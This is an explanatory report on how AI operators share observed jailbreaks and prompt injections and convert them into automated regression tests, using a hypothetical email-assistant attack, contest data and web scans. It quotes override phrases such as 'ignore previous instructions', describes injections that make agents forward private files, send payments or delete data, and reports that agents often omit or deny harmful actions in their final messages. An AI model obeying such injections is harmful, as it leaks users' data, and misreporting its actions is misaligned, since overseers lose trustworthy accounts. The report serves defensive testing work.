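# Sharing observed attacks on AI systems and turning them into automated tests

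## What does it mean to share attacks and turn them into tests?

Attack sharing is a defensive practice in which organisations that run AI systems tell one another what attackers have tried against them. Each recipient turns the report into an automated test of its own system, so a weakness found in one system gets checked for in many. The practice comes from computer security, where companies exchange threat intelligence, which is processed information about attacks and attackers that helps others defend themselves. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes an exchange for AI incidents that MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, opened in September 2024. It compares the exchange with CVE, MITRE's catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and with a similar safety programme in aviation.

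### The systems and the attacks on them

A deployed AI system consists of a model and what the operator (the organisation that runs the system) adds to it. The operator provides standing instructions, called the system prompt, and access to outside material such as documents or email. Often the operator also provides tools that let the model send messages or change files. A system that uses tools over several steps to finish a task is called an agent. Some operators built the model themselves, and others use one built by someone else.

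A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should block. For example, after a chatbot refuses a request, the user might ask again inside a story in which the chatbot plays a character without rules. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists this kind of role-play in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

In a prompt injection, an attacker, usually someone other than the user, hides instructions in material that the system will read, and the system follows them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. This can work because the model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one run of text, with no built-in boundary between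 instructions and data. Database software has such a boundary, which is how developers largely got rid of SQL injection, an older and similar attack. David C doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly.

NIST calls a prompt injection "direct" when the user types the overriding instructions and "indirect" when they are hidden in other content. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that people often conflate jailbreaks with prompt injections, and separates them by the attacker's objective. For sharing, the practical difference is that the evidence of a jailbreak is in the user's own conversation, while the evidence of an indirect injection is in a web page or message that a third party wrote.

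Data poisoning means tampering with the data a model learns from. NIST reports that around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter, which kept learning from new mail, so that later malicious messages would pass. Poisoning is hard to carry out because the attacker needs some control over training, and hard to spot in a log because the tampering and its effect can be far apart. The attacks that operators can capture and replay are therefore mostly jailbreaks and prompt injections.

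### One attack, many wordings

An attack instance is one attempt against one system, with its exact text and context. An attack pattern is the general method that many instances share. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a similar distinction for jailbreaks. An instance is a transformation that turns a plain harmful request P into an altered prompt P′, and a method is a process that produces a set of such transformations.

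If an operator stores the text of an attack and blocks any message that contains it, an attacker can get past the filter by replacing one verb with a synonym. The new message no longer matches the stored text, but it follows the same pattern and gives the model much the same request. David C warns against this kind of blocking because attackers have endless ways to rephrase.

The general pattern of an attack can be useful to far more vendors than the specific instance. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant, through which a single crafted email could make the assistant leak internal data without any action by the user. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen "in a dozen different products". Researchers found the flaw and told Microsoft. According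 to the security firm Field Effect, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The exact email would have been of little use to another vendor, but the pattern would have been useful to any vendor whose assistant reads untrusted text, can reach private data and can send data out.

Some attack patterns carry over from one AI system to another. The best figures come from a public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Some strategies worked across 21 of the 41 target behaviours and across several model families. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation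 (CAISI), adds that attacks which beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold. The evidence for jailbreaks is similar but less direct. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Pathade that sorted over 1,400 jailbreak prompts and inferred common patterns from how well they transferred. A contest with a fixed set of scenarios may make attacks look more alike than they are in real use, but that would not easily explain the transfer between models.

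### Red teaming, test cases and success rates

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before someone else does. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes manual from automated red teaming. People are inventive but expensive, and crowds of them tend to fall back on templates. In automated red teaming, one model writes an attack, a second judges the target's reply, and the first uses that judgement to revise the attack. An attack observed on a system in operation shows that real attackers use the method, which neither kind of red teaming can establish.

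To run an attack repeatedly, the operator needs a test case, which consists of an input or scenario, a description of the system under test, and a rule that decides whether the attack succeeded. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, gives an example for prompt injection, which CAISI also calls agent hijacking. CAISI used AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates settings such as an office workspace or a bank. An agent receives a legitimate user task, and the data it must read contains an instruction to do a second, malicious task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. The rule is often harder to write for a chatbot. Purpura and colleagues list keyword matching, trained text classifiers and a separate model that acts as judge. Keyword matching is easy to control but misses any harmful answer that contains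 none of the listed words.

A regression test is a test rerun after every change to check that a repaired fault has not returned. The change may be a new model version or only an edited system prompt. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) likewise recommends that red teaming in general be repeated in cycles, especially after a change to the application's structure.

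The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's aim. A rate is necessary because a model can respond differently to the same input on two occasions, so one failed attack proves little. If an attack works with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a 1% chance of success on each try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success over 392 tries. CAISI saw a milder version of this effect when it tried five malicious tasks once each and then 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every task had carried the same 57% risk on each independent try, 25 tries would have brought the average close to 100%. CAISI's results for the individual tasks differed widely, which can't be seen from a single average.

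The rate also depends on who wrote the attacks. Against a Claude model of late 2024, the strongest attack already in the framework succeeded 11% of the time. After CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for that model, the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. An operator can therefore infer from a low rate on a regression suite that old faults have stayed repaired, but can infer very little about attacks that nobody has added yet.

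Operators who want to compare results from the same shared attack must agree on the number of tries and the success rule, and check that the rule is equally accurate on each system. Chouldechova and colleagues show that two systems with a true attack success rate of 50% can appear to have rates of 60% and 46%, only because the judge makes different errors on each system's replies.

### The loop, with an email assistant as the example

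Company A runs an assistant that reads incoming mail, summarises it, drafts replies and can open and send files. A message arrives from outside with a hidden instruction, INSTRUCTION-X, meant to make the assistant forward private documents to an address the attacker controls. Five other companies, B to F, run similar assistants with different models, mail systems and permissions, and none has received INSTRUCTION-X. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's AI web browser, describes a similar hypothetical case in which an email tries to make the agent forward tax documents.

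A sharing body acts as an intermediary between the six companies. It receives reports from operators, processes them and passes them on. The attack then goes through eight steps.

| Step | What happens in the example | Who acts | What software can do without a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Observe | A's logs show the assistant trying to send a file to an unknown address | Company A | Record inputs, outputs and tool calls; flag unusual ones |
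| 2. Confirm | A replays the message in a copy of the assistant that cannot send real mail | A's security staff | Replay it many times and count the outcomes |
| 3. Generalise | An analyst describes the pattern behind INSTRUCTION-X | A or the sharing body | Draft the description; produce reworded versions (variant generation) |
| 4. Anonymise | Names, addresses and document contents come out of the record | A first, then the sharing body as a check | Find and replace most identifying details |
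| 5. Distribute | B to F receive the report | The sharing body | Send it in machine-readable form to every entitled member |
| 6. Convert into a test | B to F fit the attack to their own mail systems and tools, then run it | Each recipient, or the sharing body for all | Fill in a template, place the message in a test inbox, run the test |
| 7. Repair | Companies whose assistants fail restrict what they can send, or obtain a better model | Each operator, sometimes the model's developer | Apply a temporary block that staff approved in advance |
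| 8. Retest | Each company reruns the test and keeps it as a regression test | Each operator | Nearly all of it, after every change |

The steps do not always happen in the order listed in the table. Company A would start its own repair right after step 2, and an operator returns to step 7 if a retest fails.

Observation depends on what the operator records. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and its tool calls. He adds that failed tool calls deserve attention because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. Confirmation is the first step where a person is hard to replace. A genuine message from a colleague who wants a file sent to the accountant looks much like an attack, and only someone who knows the business can reliably tell them apart. People also have to approve the release of an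 anonymised record and check the success rule of a new test. Repair needs their judgement most, because stopping the assistant from sending files would block INSTRUCTION-X but also make the assistant much less useful.

Parts of the loop already exist separately. OpenAI describes one that runs within a single company. It trained a model to write prompt injections. The model proposes an injection, a simulator shows how the browser agent would respond, and the model revises the injection using the full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that succeed, and it used one round of this training to update the agent for all users of the browser. OpenAI also mentions adding techniques it observes outside attackers using, which is where steps 1 to 3 would connect. This is OpenAI's own account, and the method requires access to the model that a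 company like B does not have.

At step 7, B can follow David C's advice and use ordinary software to limit what the assistant may do, whatever the model decides. David C cites a simple rule that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. An assistant reading a stranger's email then could not open B's private files.

MITRE's exchange covers steps 4 and 5. Trusted contributors use it to submit and receive anonymised data on real incidents. Its designers based the record on STIX 2.1, an existing standard for machine-readable threat intelligence.

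### Sharing, reporting and response

Once Company A has confirmed the attack, it may have other duties that are easy to confuse with sharing. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief published in May by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, separates the three activities named in its title.

Information sharing is the ongoing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge, in several directions, before any particular event demands it. Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority that an event meeting set criteria has occurred. It goes one way, and a law or order usually requires it. Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it in real time, done mainly by the affected company's own staff. A is responding when it switches off its assistant's ability to send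 files. If customers' documents have already left and the law requires notice, A's letter to the regulator is reporting. Sending the pattern behind INSTRUCTION-X to the sharing body is information sharing, and so is everything that B to F receive. The Forum's members have had a voluntary sharing agreement since March 2025. The agreement permits uses that include automated benchmarks and red teaming, so it covers turning attacks into tests.

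The Forum argues that near-misses belong mostly in voluntary channels, because they will often fall below the threshold for a formal report. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to reporting obligations. Such obligations would bind its members, so they have a self-interested reason to prefer narrowly defined reporting. But the email example supports their argument about near-misses. If A's assistant had ignored INSTRUCTION-X, A would have had nothing to contain and probably nothing to report, but the same instruction might still have worked at D.

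## Who sees which attacks, and how much does pooling add?

Someone has to notice INSTRUCTION-X before anyone can turn it into a shared test. Five groups could notice it: companies that provide models, customers who build systems on those models, researchers who report flaws for a bounty, contestants in public attack competitions, and people who search the web for hidden instructions. Each group sees a different part of what attackers do. How useful a sharing body is depends on how much those parts differ, because six companies that all see the same attacks would learn little from sharing them.

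### Providers and their customers

A model provider has the widest view of attacks because its logs can contain everything its customers' systems pass to the model, including emails and web pages that no person at the customer read. This matters for indirect injection because the attack may need no direct input from the user, as Gavish (2026) notes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. If a pattern reaches a hundred customers once each, only the provider can see that it was repeated, because each customer sees a single event that looks like noise.

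The provider often lacks the context to tell whether a request to send a file to an outside address is an attack or the customer's ordinary business, and it may not know whether the customer's software then sent the file. Nobody can read all the logs, and privacy rules often restrict who may read them. Staff therefore look mostly at alerts from a safety classifier, a separate model that inspects inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Developers build these classifiers from known attacks, so the alerts over-represent attacks that resemble old ones. A new attack pattern, which other operators would most want to hear about, may not set off an alert.

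In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to summarise web pages that contained real injections. Closed-source models pointed out the injection in 25% of runs, and small open models in 5%. In six cases a model recognised the injection and followed it anyway. An operator therefore can't rely on the model itself to report an attack, though a dedicated classifier should do better than a model asked only to summarise.

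A customer such as Company A handles far less traffic but understands it better. It knows it has no dealings with the address in INSTRUCTION-X, and its software records whether the file was sent. But it sees only the attacks that suit its kind of system. Khodayari and colleagues found that instructions to favour a job candidate target hiring software, while attempts to extract secrets or run commands mainly target customer-support agents. Attempts to promote a product or website mostly target AI search. A company that runs only a support agent would learn very little from its own logs about attacks on hiring software or AI search.

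Customers also tend to discover attacks through visible effects, which a careful attacker avoids leaving. In most scenarios of the Gray Swan contest that *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* analyses, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply gave the user no sign of it. Contestants still succeeded thousands of times. An operator that waits for complaints will miss such attacks and so can't report them to a pool.

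### Bounties and competitions

Bug bounties, such as Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program and Anthropic's bounty for its Fable 5 model, pay outsiders for the flaws they report. The operator receives attacks that work on its actual product, usually with enough detail to repeat them, but it does not learn what criminals are doing. The reports are also skewed toward the flaws that the rules reward, since those are the ones people look for.

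A bounty report normally goes to one company. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes an exception that several AI developers, including Reflection, are sponsoring together. This three-week public bounty, run by Gray Swan, is for indirect prompt injections against production agent harnesses, the software that gives a model tools and carries out its actions. Reflection calls the bounty the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge to date.

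Contestants in a competition all attack the same simulated systems, which makes the results comparable across models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 against 22 models and allowed both direct and indirect attacks. The later Gray Swan contest drew 272,000 attempts and covered only indirect injection. It has since become a series, with rounds up to August 2026.

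That later contest also produced data on how often attacks carry over between models, which roughly indicates how useful one operator's report would be to another. Its researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 contest models and two others. The share that worked ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. The reruns also quantified CAISI's finding that attacks carry over mainly from stronger models to weaker ones. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models at rates between 44% and 81%. Essentially none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

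Suppose one operator had run only Opus 4.5 during the contest and another only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Opus operator would have seen successful attacks in 13 of 37 scenarios, and the Gemini operator in all 37. Pooling would give the Opus operator reports from 24 new scenarios, but most would describe attacks that its model already resisted, because attacks that had beaten any given model other than Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on Opus 4.5 no more than about 10% of the time. The Gemini operator would receive fewer reports, but each would be more likely to matter. Counting new patterns can therefore overstate the benefit of pooling to a well-defended operator and understate it for a weaker one.

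These transfer rates have several weaknesses, starting with the small sample of 44 attacks. Contestants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on the next, which makes transfer look more common than it would be among attackers working separately. Most of the rerun attacks came from those on the weaker models, which lowers the average rate on strong ones. The models also date from 2025, and results varied between versions. Only 16% of the attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two models added for the rerun, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

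Competition attacks also differ from real ones in some ways. Contestants could read the whole conversation before writing the injection and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, while a stranger who emails Company A has neither piece of information. A few skilled people also produced much of the result. The most widely applicable attack, which worked in 21 scenarios, came from a single participant who submitted 63 almost identical versions of it, and the contest would have missed it if that person had not entered. Not all sponsors see the full set of attacks. Each developer receives the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, while the UK and US government institutes receive everything.

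### Searching the web for hidden instructions

Anyone can look for injections on public websites, and several teams published their results in 2026. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots hold 2 to 3 billion pages each, and described the findings on its security blog. Software picked out pages with familiar phrases, such as "if you are an AI". Google then used its Gemini model to assess the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed what remained. Google found pranks, advice for AI summaries, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI crawlers away. It found few attempts to steal data and no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

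Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not report absolute counts, so the rise could be a few extra pages or thousands.

*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, presents 12 cases and identifies 22 techniques for building or hiding an injection. It uses the company's telemetry, the data its security systems collect in operation. In one case, a page with a scam advertisement for "military glasses" contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advert. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a deployed ad-checking system. The most common aims across the telemetry were irrelevant output (28.6%), destruction of data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation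 (9.5%), but the report doesn't state the total behind these percentages.

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani at the security company Forcepoint, describes ten verified sites from a search that started with four trigger phrases, including "ignore previous instructions". It does not give the number of pages searched or flagged. The examples include an instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal, hidden in a comment in the page's code, and a command to delete files, written in plain view. Sewani infers from templates shared across sites that attackers are using organised tooling. In a much larger collection, Google mostly saw individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks. Ten selected examples can't settle this disagreement, and Forcepoint sells protection against these attacks.

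Khodayari and colleagues provide the counts that the company reports lack. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases, then added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines that find servers by scanning internet addresses. After a partly automated review, 15,387 of the 31,206 candidates remained as real injections, on 11,722 pages. About half of the candidates were something else, such as tutorials or news articles about prompt injection. Sewani had the same difficulty, because security writers explain these attacks with the same phrases that a scanner looks for.

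The researchers then grouped injections with nearly the same wording into 363 templates. Of these, 54 accounted for 95% of injections, while 144 appeared only once. One template, an instruction to an AI system to return a fixed text indefinitely, appeared on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts. This suggests that the wording more likely had a common origin than a thousand separate authors. The researchers saw no evidence of coordination in their data, but they did see injection becoming routine. Many of the templates were not attacks in the usual sense. About 4,000 injections were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material from AI systems, and about 3,000 were meant to find out whether a visitor was a bot. A sharing body would have to decide whether it wanted reports of these.

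The recorded mix of attacks depends heavily on who collects the data. Commands to destroy data or run code make up about 1% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed, while data destruction alone makes up 14.2% in Unit 42's telemetry. Instructions to produce junk make up 55% of the Khodayari set, compared with 28.6% for irrelevant output at Unit 42. A human reader could see 236 of the 15,387 injections in the Khodayari set, under 2%, but Unit 42 puts plain visible text at 37.8% of delivery methods. The categories don't match exactly, and the two teams may count repeated injections differently. Still, the gaps are large enough to show that neither set of percentages can represent the web as a whole. An operator that based its testing priorities on just one set would test for data destruction heavily or hardly at all, depending on which it chose.

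These searches all leave out private channels, so none would have found INSTRUCTION-X in Company A's inbox. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login, including most social media. A site can also show an injection only to AI agents and a clean page to everyone else. Web scans also include attacks that don't work. When Khodayari and colleagues tried 100 of the injections on 13 models, presenting each page in four ways, the models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). Competitions have the opposite bias, because they collect attacks that work but may never have been used by criminals.

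### How much a pool adds

Imagine that six operators each have a 10% chance of seeing a certain attack pattern in a given week. If the chances are independent, the formula for repeated attack attempts applies here too, and the pool has a 47% chance of at least one sighting:

1 − (1 − 0.10)^6 ≈ 0.47.

An operator working alone would wait ten weeks on average for its first sighting, and the pool would wait a little over two. But if all six operators receive the same traffic, they all see the pattern at the same time, so the pool's chance stays at 10%. Real operators will usually fall between these cases. The table includes one intermediate case, in which the six operators are split into three pairs and both members of a pair see the same traffic.

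| Chance for one operator in a week | Pool of six, independent | Pool of six, in three identical pairs | Pool of six, all identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| 10% | 47% | 27% | 10% |
| 50% | 98% | 88% | 50% |

Pooling multiplies independent operators' chance of seeing a rare pattern almost sixfold, though from a low base. It helps less with a common pattern, because each operator would soon see it anyway. In the web data that Khodayari and colleagues collected, the 54 most frequent templates were 15% of all templates but accounted for 95% of the injections. If operators see a similar concentration, most of what a pool adds will be rare patterns. Those could still be worth having, because a rare attack can be dangerous. Attempts at data theft, for example, made up only 13 of the 15,387 injections.

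Operators also differ in size. Suppose a large provider has a 40% chance of seeing the pattern and five small companies have a 2% chance each. If their traffic is independent, the chance that at least one of them sees it is 46%. Pooling therefore adds six percentage points for the large provider and 44 for each small company.

An operator can also receive an attack without recognising it. If each of the six equal operators recognises the pattern only half the time, its weekly chance of catching the attack falls from 10% to 5%, and the pool's chance falls from 47% to 26%. These figures assume that the operators' failures to recognise the pattern are also independent. If all six use the same classifier and it misses the pattern, none of them will report it, however varied their traffic. A pool of operators with different detection methods could therefore be more useful than a larger pool that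 relies on one method.

### Estimating what nobody has reported

Two observers can use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many patterns exist in total. Ecologists count animals in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them and checking how many of the next catch have marks. Say one observer has 200 patterns, another has 150, and 30 appear on both lists. The second observer has found 30 of the first observer's 200, or 15%. If the second list is an independent sample, it should also contain about 15% of all patterns, so the total is about 150 / 0.15 = 1,000. In general,

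estimated total = (patterns on list 1 × patterns on list 2) / patterns on both.

Together the observers have 200 + 150 − 30 = 320 different patterns, about 32% of the estimated total. The other 680 are inferred from the small overlap.

The estimate is too low if the same patterns are easy for both observers to find. Suppose there are 1,000 patterns, but both observers' detectors can recognise only the same 400. Independent lists of 200 and 150 drawn from those 400 would share about 75 patterns. The formula would then give 200 × 150 / 75 = 400, which leaves out the 600 patterns that neither detector can recognise. The observers would hold 275 patterns between them and believe they had 69% of the total, when they had 27.5%.

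The published web searches have this problem. Google, Sewani, and Khodayari and colleagues all began with phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so all three would miss an injection that avoids the usual phrases. Close agreement between their lists would not show how many such injections exist. Khodayari and colleagues accordingly call their count a lower bound.

The formula can also overestimate the total. If one observer handles only email and the other only software code, they may have almost no attacks in common, and the estimate will be far too high. Inconsistent matching has the same effect. Two companies that compare exact wordings will count differently worded versions of one pattern as separate attacks, find little overlap and conclude that far more attacks remain unseen than really do.

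The figures from Khodayari and colleagues allow a rough estimate with real data. Common Crawl supplied 283 templates, Censys 99 and Shodan 18, and the three together had 363 different ones. Censys and Shodan therefore added 80 templates, an increase of 28% over Common Crawl alone. They shared between 19 and 37 templates with Common Crawl, depending on how much they overlap with each other. The formula then gives a total of between 900 and 1,500 templates, which would mean that the team found between a quarter and two fifths of them. The shared search phrases lower this estimate and the differences in the kinds of server each source covers raise it, but these figures don't show which effect is larger. Each template is also a group of similar wordings, so the number of underlying attack patterns is probably much smaller.

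The formula doesn't work for lists of selected examples. One of Sewani's ten sites is also among the 16 web addresses that Unit 42 lists, so the formula gives a total of 160. That total is meaningless because each team chose its most interesting cases. The overlap also depends on what is compared. Both lists also include a page whose metadata tries to get AI agents to donate through the payment company Stripe, but the pages are on different sites, so the match would show up when comparing patterns but not addresses.

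### Evidence from conventional threat feeds

In conventional computer security, a wide range of public and commercial sources distribute threat intelligence (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019, *Reading the Tea Leaves*). Much of it comes as feeds, which are lists of indicators such as internet addresses, domain names and the digital fingerprints of malicious files.

*A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) found almost no overlap between the indicators from two leading commercial vendors, or between either vendor's indicators and those in four large open feeds. To check whether the vendors were just following different attackers, the researchers also compared indicators for 22 groups that both vendors claimed to track. The average overlap was still only 2.5% to 4.0%. When an indicator appeared in both vendors' feeds, the slower vendor had it a month later on average.

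If the two feeds were independent samples, an overlap of 2.5% to 4.0% would suggest that each vendor saw only that share of the groups' indicators, and that both together saw well under a tenth. The vendors probably have different customers and collection methods, which would reduce the overlap and make their coverage look worse than it is. Even so, a buyer of one feed had no good reason to think it complete. The low overlap can support pooling, because combining the feeds nearly doubles the number of indicators, but it also suggests that the combined list would still miss most of the groups' indicators.

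Jin, Kim and colleagues later collected about 6 million publicly shared threat records in STIX, the format on which MITRE based the records in its AI incident exchange, and studied their volume, timeliness, coverage and quality. Sharing is well established in conventional security, yet they note that few empirical studies have examined how effective such data is in mitigating attacks.

The low overlap should carry over to AI wherever operators exchange exact attack texts. An attacker can reword a prompt at least as easily as move to a new internet address, so two operators facing the same attack pattern may well have no texts in common. The delay could carry over too, since it partly reflects how long different observers take to encounter the same threat. A company that sells AI threat data may have large gaps in its coverage even if it monitors a lot of traffic.

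The comparison is weaker for attack patterns. An internet address identifies one piece of an attacker's equipment and is useful only until the attacker abandons it. A prompt injection pattern can work on many systems and stay in use for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues looked for copies of pages with injections from a year earlier, and 66% of the copies they found already contained one. Lists of patterns should therefore overlap more than lists of addresses. A pool of patterns would grow more slowly, but each entry would protect more members for longer. AI operators also depend on a fairly small number of model providers, and a provider may already see much of what its customers would report. In that case, pooling among customers of the same provider would add less than pooling across providers.

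Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much coverage AI operators gain by pooling their reports. The 28% increase from adding Censys and Shodan comes closest, but a single team ran all three searches with the same phrases, and none of the sources was an operator. To measure the gain properly, several operators would need to record attacks over the same weeks, agree on when two attacks count as the same pattern, and compare each operator's list with the combined one. Someone would also need to check a random sample of traffic that set off no alerts, because a pattern that every detector missed wouldn't be on any operator's list.

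## How does an observed attack become an automated test?

Company A has one email that made one assistant try to send a private file. Companies B to F need a version that runs on their own systems and gives a result that software can read. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) outlines the usual route. Testers or automated attackers search for inputs that break a system, staff triage the ones that work, and some of these become reproducible regression tests. An attack from a real attacker can follow the same route. A small mistake in the conversion can produce a test that every system passes, including the vulnerable ones.

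### From one email to a reusable test

A's analyst starts by replaying the email in a copy of the assistant, say 20 times. If the assistant tries to send the file in 14 of them, the attack's baseline success rate is 70%. The analyst then removes one part of the email at a time, such as the greeting, the signature or an invoice number, and replays the rest. If removing a part doesn't lower the rate, that part is incidental. This process takes more runs than isolating the cause of an ordinary software bug, because a drop from 14 successes to 11 could easily be chance.

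The system around the email matters as much as its text. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, had AI agents convert public reports of agent failures into 108 tests, 60 of which involve an attacker. In the main runs, none of five current models did harm in 51 of the tests. For 11 of those, the report had left out a product detail that the harm depended on, and 8 of the 11 produced the harm once the researchers added it. In four prompt injections, the missing detail was that the product automatically displayed images in the assistant's reply, which sent data out without a click. Wang and colleagues add that reports seldom give the model version, the system prompt or the conversation before the harmful action. A report should record all of these, along with the assistant's tools and permissions.

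A description in words can also leave out too much. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns jailbreak papers into runnable tests. For five attacks, it compares tests written from the paper alone with tests written from the paper and its original code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, and for one attack the difference was almost 49 percentage points. B could therefore receive an accurate description, write a weak test from it and wrongly conclude that its assistant is safe.

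Next, the analyst names the pattern. *Writing a Probe*, the contributor guide for the open-source language model testing tool garak, recommends naming an attack after its technique and keeping the goal separate. For INSTRUCTION-X, the technique is an instruction hidden in incoming mail, and the goal is to send a private file to an outsider. B can then combine the technique with another goal, such as deleting calendar entries. A's names, addresses and file names become parameters, which each recipient fills with invented equivalents from its own test mailbox.

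An assistant that refused every request would pass a suite made up only of attacks, so the analyst adds harmless cases that resemble attacks. A colleague might ask for a file to go to the accountant, and the assistant should send it. A security newsletter might quote an injection as an example, and the assistant should summarise the newsletter as usual. Wang and colleagues' results show why these cases are needed. When a simulated user had to confirm the agent's actions, none of the five models did harm in a total of 135 runs. But GPT-5.6-luna finished its task in only 7 of 27 such runs, compared with 94 of 234 runs without a defence.

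A should also check that the test can detect a failure. Wang and colleagues run a scripted reckless agent, which has to trigger the success rule, and a scripted careful one, which must not. They also run a matched control, which is the same scenario without the suspected cause. For an injection, the control replaces the injected text with neutral text of equal length. If the file still leaves the mailbox in the control, something other than the injection is responsible. Across all their tests, the five models did harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the cause present and in at most 1% of control runs.

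Even careful converters can produce different tests from the same attack. Wang and colleagues had another AI model rebuild 11 of the incidents without seeing the existing versions. Harm occurred in 11 of 30 runs with one set of tests and 11 of 33 with the other, but the two versions agreed for only 6 of the 11 incidents on whether the harm recurred. Each version ran about three times, so some of the disagreement is probably due to chance. The disagreement is still a reason for the sharing body to convert each attack once and send everyone the same test.

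The test then gets a version number. Any change to the payload, scenario or success rule creates a new version, because such changes can alter the success rate even if the assistant stays the same. Established tests change too. CAISI, for example, spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo's default scenarios and extending the framework. Each company runs the current version before every release. Wang and colleagues put the cost of rerunning their collection on one model at $0.54 to $47.

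### The finished record

For INSTRUCTION-X, the record might look like this, with invented values and a placeholder for the attack text.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier and version | MAIL-014, version 1.2 |
| Technique | Instruction hidden in incoming mail |
| Goal | Send a private file to an outsider |
| Origin | Seen on a deployed assistant; worked in 14 of 20 replays |
| System under test | Assistant that can read mail, open files and send messages; model version, system prompt and display settings recorded |
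| User's task | Summarise today's unread mail |
| Scenario | Test inbox with ten messages, one of them from OUTSIDE-SENDER |
| Payload | INSTRUCTION-X (placeholder), naming PRIVATE-FILE and OUTSIDE-ADDRESS |
| Parameters | OUTSIDE-SENDER, OUTSIDE-ADDRESS, PRIVATE-FILE, MARKER |
| Variants | 30 fixed wordings, plus a new set for each release |
| Success rule | MARKER, a unique string inside PRIVATE-FILE, reaches any destination outside the test company |
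| Control | Same message, with neutral text of equal length as the payload |
| Harmless look-alikes | Colleague's request to send a file to the accountant; newsletter that quotes an injection |
| Runs and threshold | 300 attack runs; any success stops the release until staff have reviewed it |
| Possible outcomes | Resisted; attempted but blocked; succeeded; no valid reply |
| Handling | Sharing body's members only |

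Staff could misread a result without the outcomes "attempted but blocked" and "no valid reply". If the assistant calls the mail tool and a separate rule stops the message, the company is protected, but the model still followed the injection, and the risk returns if someone removes the rule. An empty reply may show only that the test did not run properly or that a filter stopped it. When Wang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 of the tests. They left those tests out of the harm rate. Counting them as resisted would have made the model look safer.

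### Deciding whether the attack succeeded

The most reliable success rule for an agent checks what happened. In the email test, code searches the test mail server and the network log for MARKER instead of asking the assistant, because agents often misreport their actions. In the harmful runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 cases for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 18 of 49 for GPT-5.6-luna.

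Such a rule can still be too narrow. A rule that checks only for mail sent to OUTSIDE-ADDRESS would miss a file that left through an image link or went to a different address. The record therefore defines success by where the private content ends up, regardless of how it gets there.

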